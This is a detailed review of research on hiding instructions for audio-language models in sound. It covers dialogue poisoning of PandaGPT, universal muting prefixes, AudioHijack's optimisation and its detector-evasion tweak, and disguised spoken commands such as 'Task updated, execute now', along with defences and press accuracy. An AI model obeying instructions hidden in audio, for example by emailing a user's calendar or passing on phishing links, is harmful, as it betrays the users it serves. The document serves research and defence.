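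The loss makes the difference clear. To make a recogniser like Whisper output a target transcript $t$, the attacker minimises

$$-\sum_m \log P(t_m \mid x+\delta,\ t_{<m})$$

To make an assistant give a target response $r$, the attacker minimises

$$-\sum_m \log P(r_m \mid x+\delta,\ c,\ r_{<m})$$

where $c$ is the rest of the input, including the user's request. Suppose a perturbation produces the attacker's response 95% of the time when the user writes "Summarise this meeting" but only 5% of the time for "What did we decide?". An attacker who tests only the first request will think the attack nearly perfect, yet if users choose the two equally often, it works half the time. The attacker therefore averages the loss over many plausible requests, just as attackers who use loudspeakers average over rooms.

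### The first demonstration with sound

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the earliest work on hiding instructions for a language model in sound. Its attacks target two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, but only PandaGPT accepts sound, so the audio evidence comes from one model.

In the assumed scenario, an innocent user receives an audio clip, perhaps by email, and asks a chatbot about it. The attacker has the model's parameters but can't see or influence the conversation. The chatbot doesn't need internet access, because the user gives it the clip.

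The obvious method, adding a spoken instruction to the clip, didn't work on PandaGPT. The researchers also considered making the clip's internal representation match that of a written instruction, but PandaGPT's sound encoder compresses a whole clip into a vector the size its language model uses for a single token, which leaves little room for a sentence. Replacing that vector would also remove the information about the original sound, so the chatbot could no longer answer questions about it.

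They therefore used the standard method for adversarial examples, adjusting the audio until the model gave a response they had chosen. They didn't know what the user would ask, so they used likely requests as stand-ins. In the experiments, the user asked "Can you describe this sound?"

In one example, PandaGPT responded with a phishing message that tried to lure the user to a malicious website. The other used what Bagdasaryan and colleagues call dialogue poisoning, in which the audio makes the chatbot begin its first reply by stating that it will always follow a certain instruction, here to mention Italy. A chatbot receives the earlier conversation with each new question, so the instruction becomes part of its written input. PandaGPT mentioned Italy in its later replies. The perturbation has to control only the first reply, because the model already tends to follow instructions in its input.

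The experiments show that such an attack is possible, but the paper gives no success rates. PandaGPT's word choice was partly random, so the same clip may produce a different conversation next time. The researchers put no limit on the size of the perturbation and didn't try to hide it. The user can also read the planted instruction in the chatbot's first reply, a weakness that Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledged and *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) later criticised.

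### One sound against many requests

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provided the measurements that the 2023 paper lacked, though for simpler goals. It extended earlier attacks that used prefixes to mute Whisper or switch it to translation, which four of the five researchers had worked on. Their main target was Qwen2-Audio, which joins the encoder from Whisper large-v3 to a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They also tested Granite-Speech, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters.

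A muting prefix of 0.64 seconds, which is long enough to mute Whisper, silenced none of the test clips on Qwen2-Audio. A 1.6-second prefix silenced 96% of them, and a 3.2-second prefix silenced almost all. Ma and colleagues attribute the need for a longer prefix to model size, since Qwen2-Audio is about nine times as large as the medium version of Whisper.

On Granite-Speech, the 3.2-second prefix silenced 98.5% of clips with greedy decoding but only 46% with beam search. The researchers attribute the difference to a default beam search setting that favours longer outputs, which was not chosen as a defence.

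The muting prefix was trained with the request "Transcribe the speech", then tested on Qwen2-Audio with other requests. It silenced 99.7% of audiobook clips when the request was for a French translation and 97% when it was for the speaker's gender. The paper reports a rate of over 97% for other requests on English speech, but its table shows 85% for the gender question on TED talks. With German speech, the rate was 74% for transcription and 59% for translation into French. The prefix may work so well across requests because an empty response is the same whatever the user asked.

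In their task-control attack, the user asks for a French translation, but the prefix makes Qwen2-Audio transcribe the speech in English instead. The transcripts had a word error rate of 6.3%, compared with 5.2% when the user asked for a transcript. The prefix worked equally well on requests for a Chinese translation, which were not used in its training.

Other requests gave less predictable results. When the researchers asked for the speaker's gender in French, the model still got the gender right 91.5% of the time, but it usually answered in English. This prefix was trained on the model's own transcripts. A second prefix, trained on transcripts written by people, often made the model transcribe the speech instead of answering, and accuracy on the plain gender question fell from 93% to 61%. Both prefixes were trained to produce the same effect, and both did so on the requests used in training.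 An attacker who can't see the request therefore can't be sure what the sound will do.

Ma and colleagues also trained prefixes that silence only some speakers. The loss rewards an empty response for one group and the normal transcript for the other, so the prefix has to exploit differences between the groups that the model detects. The table shows how many of the intended clips each prefix silenced, with no limit on the prefix's loudness and with its amplitude capped at 2% of the maximum a file can hold.

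| Clips the attacker wants to silence | No limit | 2% cap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.9% | 98% |
| Women only | 92% | 85% |
| Men only | 71% | 68% |
| English, but not French | 85% | 22% |
| English, but not Chinese | 85% | 18% |
| French, but not English | 62% | 33% |
| Chinese, but not English | 93% | 64% |

Without a cap, the prefix meant to silence women also silenced 15% of the men's clips. Qwen2-Audio transcribed more of the speech when it assigned a higher probability to the speaker being male. The cap barely affected general muting but greatly weakened the attacks that depend on language.

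These prefixes could hide one group's speech from a service that handles each recording separately. The results don't show that a prefix could remove one person from a meeting, because each test clip had a single speaker and the attack either ends the response or lets it continue.

The attacker also needs the model's parameters, and Ma and colleagues tested only audio files. They describe the capped prefixes as effectively undetectable to listeners but ran no listening test. A 3.2-second noise could be easy to notice even when it is quiet. Researchers soon tested playback in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025). They played noise through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio.

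Task control is closer to prompt injection than to a false transcript, because it changes what the model does with the user's request. But the attacker chooses a task that the model already performs, and researchers can use a reference transcript to check whether the attack succeeded. Making a model send an email that nobody asked for is more demanding than this.

### Whether this is a new problem

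Chen and colleagues argue that prompt injection through sound is "not a straightforward extension" of adversarial audio. In their account, earlier attacks control the whole input and push a model across a decision boundary, while an attack on an audio-language model controls only the audio and has to steer an open-ended response. The attack therefore depends heavily on context, which it has to handle while keeping the perturbation small. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) say that the usual formal description of text prompt injection doesn't carry over directly to audio, because people can easily hear an instruction that is simply read aloud, and such an instruction works poorly in noisy places.

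The contrast with earlier attacks is partly overstated. It fits Alzantot and colleagues' model, which chooses one word from a short list, but not Whisper, whose decoder is itself a language model, or the prefixes that work on speech the attacker has never heard. Chen and colleagues also start from the usual objective for adversarial examples, which combines the loss on a target output with a penalty for changing the audio. They then average over requests using expectation over transformation. In the two formulas above, the only new term is $c$.

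False transcripts could already cause actions. In 2019, the altered songs in *Devil's Whisper* made an Amazon Echo carry out commands. In those attacks, though, the hidden command replaced the user's request, and an assistant could in principle have rejected it by checking who was speaking. In the meeting example, the request is genuine and comes from the right person. To answer it, the assistant has to listen to the recording without following the instructions in it.

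If the assistant is a cascade, the attacker can use an ordinary attack on the recogniser and then rely on the language model to follow the resulting text. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this second step may be easier with text than with sound. They placed instructions in documents that a user had asked a model about, supplied each document either as text or as synthetic speech, and counted how often the model tried to carry out the attacker's action.

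| Model | Instruction followed as text | Instruction followed as speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 27.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 50.5% | 15.8% |

The models could still answer most questions about the spoken documents, so they had understood the speech. Zhang and colleagues think the gap arises because developers teach models to follow instructions mainly through text, and use speech mostly as material to transcribe. Their best evidence is that attacks hidden in pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often after they trained three models on harmless instructions shown as pictures. Training assistants for spoken conversation may likewise make attacks hidden in audio more likely to succeed.

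This complicates the idea that cascades are safer because a filter can read the transcript. Without a good filter, turning speech into text may give a hidden instruction more influence. The evidence is limited to two models and plain synthetic speech, and the text was a clean document rather than a recogniser's output.

The gap also offers little protection against an optimised perturbation, which makes the attacker's chosen response more probable whether or not the model tends to follow speech. In dialogue poisoning, that response contains an instruction, which the model is more likely to follow once it is text in the conversation. This might help explain why PandaGPT didn't follow a spoken instruction but followed one that the audio had made it write, though its encoder may simply have lost the spoken words.

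## Hidden instructions in sound: the experiments of 2026

The 2023 experiments on PandaGPT showed that a sound could plant an instruction in a chatbot's reply, but they gave no success rates. Chen and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and two universities in Singapore, have since measured how often such an attack works on 13 newer audio-language models. They presented the attack, which they call AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

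Like the attack on PandaGPT, AudioHijack controls what the model writes first. Suppose a user uploads a song altered by the attack and asks which instruments are playing. The model's reply begins by saying that it will email the user's calendar to an outside address. A language model generates each word based on the text so far, so after this opening it will probably send the email. Because the instruction appears in the model's own output, the attack also works on models that don't follow spoken instructions.

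The attacker has the model's parameters and can alter the recording, but can't see the user's request, whether typed or spoken.

### Gradients through audio tokens

Four of the 13 models turn sound into tokens before it reaches the language model. An encoder computes features for each short stretch of sound, and the model replaces them with the nearest entry in a fixed list. As with rounding in MP3, a small change to the sound usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the true gradient is zero.

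Carlini and Wagner got past MP3 by computing the gradient as if the codec had changed nothing. That shortcut fails here because the language model looks up each token in a table of its own, whose vectors differ in length from the encoder's. Chen and colleagues instead use Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which gives every token $k$ a weight that depends on its distance $d_k$ from the sound's features:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((-d_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((-d_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

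Here $g_k$ is random noise and $\tau$ sets how evenly the weights are spread. (The formula printed in the paper takes the logarithm of a negative number, so this is the standard version.) The model still receives one token at a time, but the attacker computes the gradient as if the model had received a mixture of all the tokens in these proportions.

Suppose the features are a single number and the list has entries at 10, 20 and 30. A sound at 12 becomes the first token, and the attacker needs the second. Moving the sound to 13 doesn't change the token, but it raises the weight of the second token from 31% to 35% (ignoring the noise, and with $\tau$ at 10, the value Chen and colleagues used). The optimiser can use this increase to find the right direction.

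The other nine models pass continuous features to the language model, and ordinary gradients work on them.

### Requests the attacker can't see

Chen and colleagues prepared each sound on 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. They also looked at the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. When an attack failed on an unfamiliar request, more of the attention had gone to the request and less to the audio. They therefore added a term to the loss:

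$$\ell_{att} = \max(\kappa - W,\ 0)$$

$W$ is the share of attention, averaged over the whole network, that goes to the audio while the model writes the response the attacker wants. The optimisation applies a penalty while this share is below $\kappa$, which is set at only 1.5%.

Most of the benefit came from preparing each sound for many requests. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, a sound prepared for one typed and one spoken request succeeded on 18% to 65% of unseen requests, depending on the attacker's goal. Sounds prepared for many requests succeeded on more than 77%. The attention term added 11 to 33 percentage points for sounds prepared for two requests, but only 1 to 14 for sounds prepared for many. Twenty requests were enough for a success rate above 64%.

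### A change that resembles an echo

The attack has to take place while the user may be listening. Instead of adding a signal to the carrier, Chen and colleagues split it into frames of about 0.2 seconds and convolve each frame with its own short echo pattern $\delta_k$. Every pattern starts as the same measured room echo, $\delta_0$, and the optimiser then adjusts them separately. A penalty keeps the result $x'$ close to the carrier with the ordinary echo:

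$$\ell_{pen} = \lVert x' - x * \delta_0 \rVert_2$$

Convolution only reshapes existing sound, so the change fades when the carrier falls silent, whereas an added hiss would become noticeable.

The echo version had signal-to-noise ratios of 29 to 30 dB, compared with 22 to 27 dB for an attack that adds a signal and penalises its energy. The comparison is biased toward the echo version because only its figures leave out the ordinary echo. The researchers also ran no listening test.

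### Results on 13 open models

The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tried to make them claim that they couldn't hear the audio, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a malicious link, adopt a persona such as a pirate, or misuse a tool. They tested the first five goals on all 13 models, with ten target responses and 13,000 trials in total. The average success rate for each goal was between 84% and 94%, as scored by three language models.

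SpeechGPT was the exception, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens. The other two models that rely entirely on tokens have more than 16,300, so an attacker can adjust the input to those models in much finer steps. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on comparing one model with two others that differ from it in other ways.

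Only three of the models can use tools. The researchers gave these models web search, file download, a calendar and email. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called the right tool, in valid syntax, with the attacker's arguments. The ranges in the table cover two ways of writing the target response.

| Action the attacker wanted | Ultravox v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
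|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% matches the lowest and highest per-goal averages in this table, so both ends of the range come from three models, not all 13.

Voxtral-Mini did best on the last task because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. An application could require this confirmation itself and show the user the email's real recipient and contents, so that it doesn't depend on a model whose reply the attacker already controls.

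Most of the carriers were 15 seconds long. To test longer recordings, Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of company earnings calls and aimed for one of the simplest goals, making the smallest model claim that it couldn't hear. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with a one-minute recording and 58% of the time with a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised its success rate to 89%. They tested nothing longer because their two graphics cards ran out of memory, so we don't know how well the attack would work on an hour-long meeting.

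### Services from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then sent altered audio to three commercial services, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The table shows how often each service did what the attacker wanted.

| | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used to prepare the audio | Open version of the same model | Open version of the same model | Voxtral-Mini |
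| Claim not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two services, the attackers had a public copy of essentially the model they were attacking, so this is barely transfer in Carlini and Wagner's sense. Voxtral-Small is a harder test because it combines Voxtral-Mini's audio encoder with a different and much larger language model. Attacks on it succeeded about 45% of the time on average across the six goals, compared with 72% to 75% for the other two. The goal that required an exact link transferred least well to the new language model, probably because one wrong character breaks the link.

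These rates also overstate what an attacker could expect from a new sound, because the researchers sent, for each goal, 50 examples that had already worked on their own copy. The paper's claim that locally made audio can "reliably" manipulate the services is therefore too strong for several of the goals.

The researchers defined the tools themselves, as they had for the open models. The experiment shows that the services will request a harmful action, but the researchers didn't test a finished product with its own permissions and checks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks still transfer poorly between model families, and they didn't attack the closed models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

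### Defences against AudioHijack

The simplest defence they tried was a warning in the prompt, with one example of a normal exchange and one of an injection. It reduced the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points, except when the goal was a refusal or a malicious link. The audio had been prepared for the model without the warning, so the attack wasn't designed to overcome it.

Asking the model to check whether its own reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and flagged 4% of normal replies. The check almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse to help or falsely claim that the audio was empty, since a model might give either reply without being attacked.

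*WaveGuard*'s distortions did little better than guessing, with an AUC below 0.6 for all four tested. *WaveGuard* compares transcripts, but an assistant's answers vary too much for that, so the experiment measured the change in the model's output probabilities instead. This substitution may partly explain the poor result. Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model and measuring the same kind of change worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. But at the threshold where the miss and false-alarm rates were equal, both were between 21% and 36%.

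The attention weights gave the best results. In every layer, the researchers subtracted the attention on the user's request from the attention on the audio, then trained a simple classifier on the differences. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 0.98, and its recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 0.93. When the attacker lowered $\kappa$ from 1.5% to 1%, precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 points.

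Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If the researchers used equal numbers of attacked and normal recordings, a precision of 0.98 implies a false positive rate of about 1.9%. At that rate, if one in 10,000 recordings were an attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

The adaptive attack was also mild. It only aimed for less attention and left the detector's score out of the loss, whereas other researchers broke earlier detectors by including their scores. The attention term adds only 1 to 14 points when the attacker prepares for many requests, so an attacker could probably drop it and lose little. Attention on the audio rises during the optimisation even without the term, so the detector might still catch the attack, but nobody has reported testing this.

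### What the press reported

News reports in May 2026 made the attack sound much closer to everyday life. Futurism described a background video whose inaudible sounds hijack a smart speaker and expose its owner's photos and bank accounts. According to Inc. Russia, playing ordinary media near a device connected to an assistant is enough to carry out the attack. ChannelNews' *Hidden Audio Attacks Could Turn AI Assistants Into Security Risks* also warned smart speaker owners.

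Chen and colleagues gave the model the altered audio as a file, along with the user's request, and report no test with a loudspeaker, a microphone or a smart speaker. They leave the evaluation of integrated platforms and devices to future work. They also did not adapt the sounds to a room's acoustics, and earlier attacks without this step mostly failed when played aloud.

The paper describes three scenarios: a user uploads a doctored recording, a participant in an online meeting sends the sound through their own feed, and an agent fetches media from websites or messages by itself. In the last scenario, the user does nothing, but the sound still arrives as data and doesn't travel through the air.

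"Inaudible" is also wrong because AudioHijack alters sound that people can hear, in a way that passes for echo. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją* wrote of malicious frequencies that the human ear cannot register, which describes DolphinAttack's ultrasound instead. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* is more careful in its text, which calls the changes "nearly imperceptible". The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) describes an attack called NUIT that is closer to the headlines, since its signals can reach a device's microphone from the loudspeakers of a laptop, a car or a smart home device.

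Infobae wrote that attacks made for open models carry over easily to commercial systems. It explained that both companies base some of their products on these open models, but it did not mention that the success rate fell as low as 14% for one goal on one service.

The most detailed account came from the magazine IEEE Spectrum and was reposted by AI Nexus Daily as *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026). In it, the paper's lead author, Meng Chen, says that training a signal takes half an hour. That matches the paper's timing for the easiest case in its tests on long recordings, a one-minute recording and the smallest model, but a ten-minute recording took 107 minutes. Chen also says that his team has since injected audio into a live voice chat in real time, but that work is unpublished.

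Eugene Bagdasarian, who led the 2023 work on PandaGPT, told the magazine that compression and other processing could weaken the signal in practice. But he considers attacks through sound and images an essentially unsolved problem.

The researchers had told both companies about the attack and sent them examples. Microsoft replied to the magazine that the study tested the model directly, that applications usually contain other protections, and that the company gives developers tools to add them. Microsoft described the experiment fairly but didn't say whether it had changed anything or how well the other protections work. Mistral did not respond.

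The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the research as an "AI Incident" that directly caused harm. The entry names no victim and describes only the laboratory demonstration. Its text is labeled as AI-generated, so the entry is not evidence that anybody has used the attack.

Other groups can check the results because the team released its code in March 2026 as *Artifact of AudioHijack (IEEE S&P 2026)* (2026), and the code runs on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

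### Commands played under the user's own speech

A second set of experiments, from July 2026, did reach closed models and use loudspeakers. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu and colleagues (not the group behind *GhostPrefix*) played a disguised spoken command while the user was talking. They took a synthetic voice reading the command, made it hard for people to hear or follow, and mixed it with the user's request, without optimising the sound against any model. The command often began with a phrase such as "Task updated, execute now" so that the model would treat it as a new instruction.

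This revives the approach of *Hidden Voice Commands* and *DolphinAttack*, and it needs no access to the model. Liu and colleagues tested ten disguises on 11 models, using 200 pairs that each matched a user's request with an attacker's command. The models worked in a sandbox with simulated tools, and another language model helped judge whether they had followed the attacker's command.

The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely with the disguise. Commands in a foreign language succeeded 72% of the time, sped-up commands 42%, and whispered ones 6%. Ultrasound in the style of *DolphinAttack* had the highest success rate, at 82%, but the main tests used digital mixtures, so that figure depends on how well the researchers simulated a microphone.

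Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 3 Pro (69%) and least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (27%). But without an attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may simply have missed many of the attacker's commands. Liu and colleagues suggest that better hearing makes a model more vulnerable. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was a partial exception in their results, since it carried out 93.5% of ordinary requests but followed the attacker only 45% of the time.

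A user might well notice these attacks, because their own request would usually fail. The models completed 76% of users' requests without an attack but only 25% with one.

In physical tests, some foreign-language commands still worked at distances of 2 to 5 metres. The researchers also tried some of the attacks with volunteers on the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial device whose assistant can operate apps. They call the physical results case-level evidence, which seems right given how few devices they tested. A foreign-language command played near a phone is therefore closer to the scenario described in the press than AudioHijack is, although people can hear it.

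In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026), the attacker plays a sound wave at or below the lower limit of human hearing while the user speaks. The attacker designs the wave on one reference model and then uses it unchanged against others. According to the paper, researchers have done little to detect such interference.

### Later defences

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that separates the incoming sound into two tracks. It blocks the request if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains meaningful words. The defence cut the attacks' average success rate across the ten disguises from 49% to 14%, but the ultrasonic attack still worked 34% of the time and the foreign-language attack 29%.

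The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of requests with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases. They also say the defence is less reliable against a recording or a good clone of the user's own voice. It would probably miss AudioHijack too, because that attack contains no second speaker to separate out.

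Much of the other recent work on defences concerns jailbreaks. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) divides these defences into filters around the model, changes made while the model runs, and further training. SPIRIT is of the second kind. According to MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model*, it finds the units inside a speech model that react most to adversarial noise and alters their activity, without retraining the model. *AEGIS* (2026) also relies on signals inside the model. Its tests cover six audio-language models and include jailbreak types left out of its training.

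Protection against jailbreaks may not help much against prompt injection. The tests of *AEGIS* count the replies that a safety classifier labels unsafe. A reply that says the audio is empty, or that sends an ordinary-looking email to the wrong person, contains nothing that such a classifier would label unsafe. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that the results of their attack can comply with every safety policy and still harm the user.

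Tests of injected speech don't necessarily cover adversarial audio either. *AnchorPrompt* (October 2026) trains a short sequence of vectors, placed beside the written prompt, to make the model more robust. Its test of "adversarial audio injection" uses a synthetic voice that states a wrong answer inside the recording. This is closer to a misleading speaker than to a sound optimised against the model, so success on this test wouldn't show that the method stops AudioHijack.

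Zhang and colleagues defended against hidden instructions by converting untrusted text into speech, because the models they tested rarely followed spoken instructions. With this defense, GPT-Audio-Mini's score on the user's task under attack fell from 100% to 91%, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's rose from 82% to 93%. The researchers don't recommend the method for real use, since it adds cost and delay and limits document length. It also offers no protection when the attacker supplies the audio.
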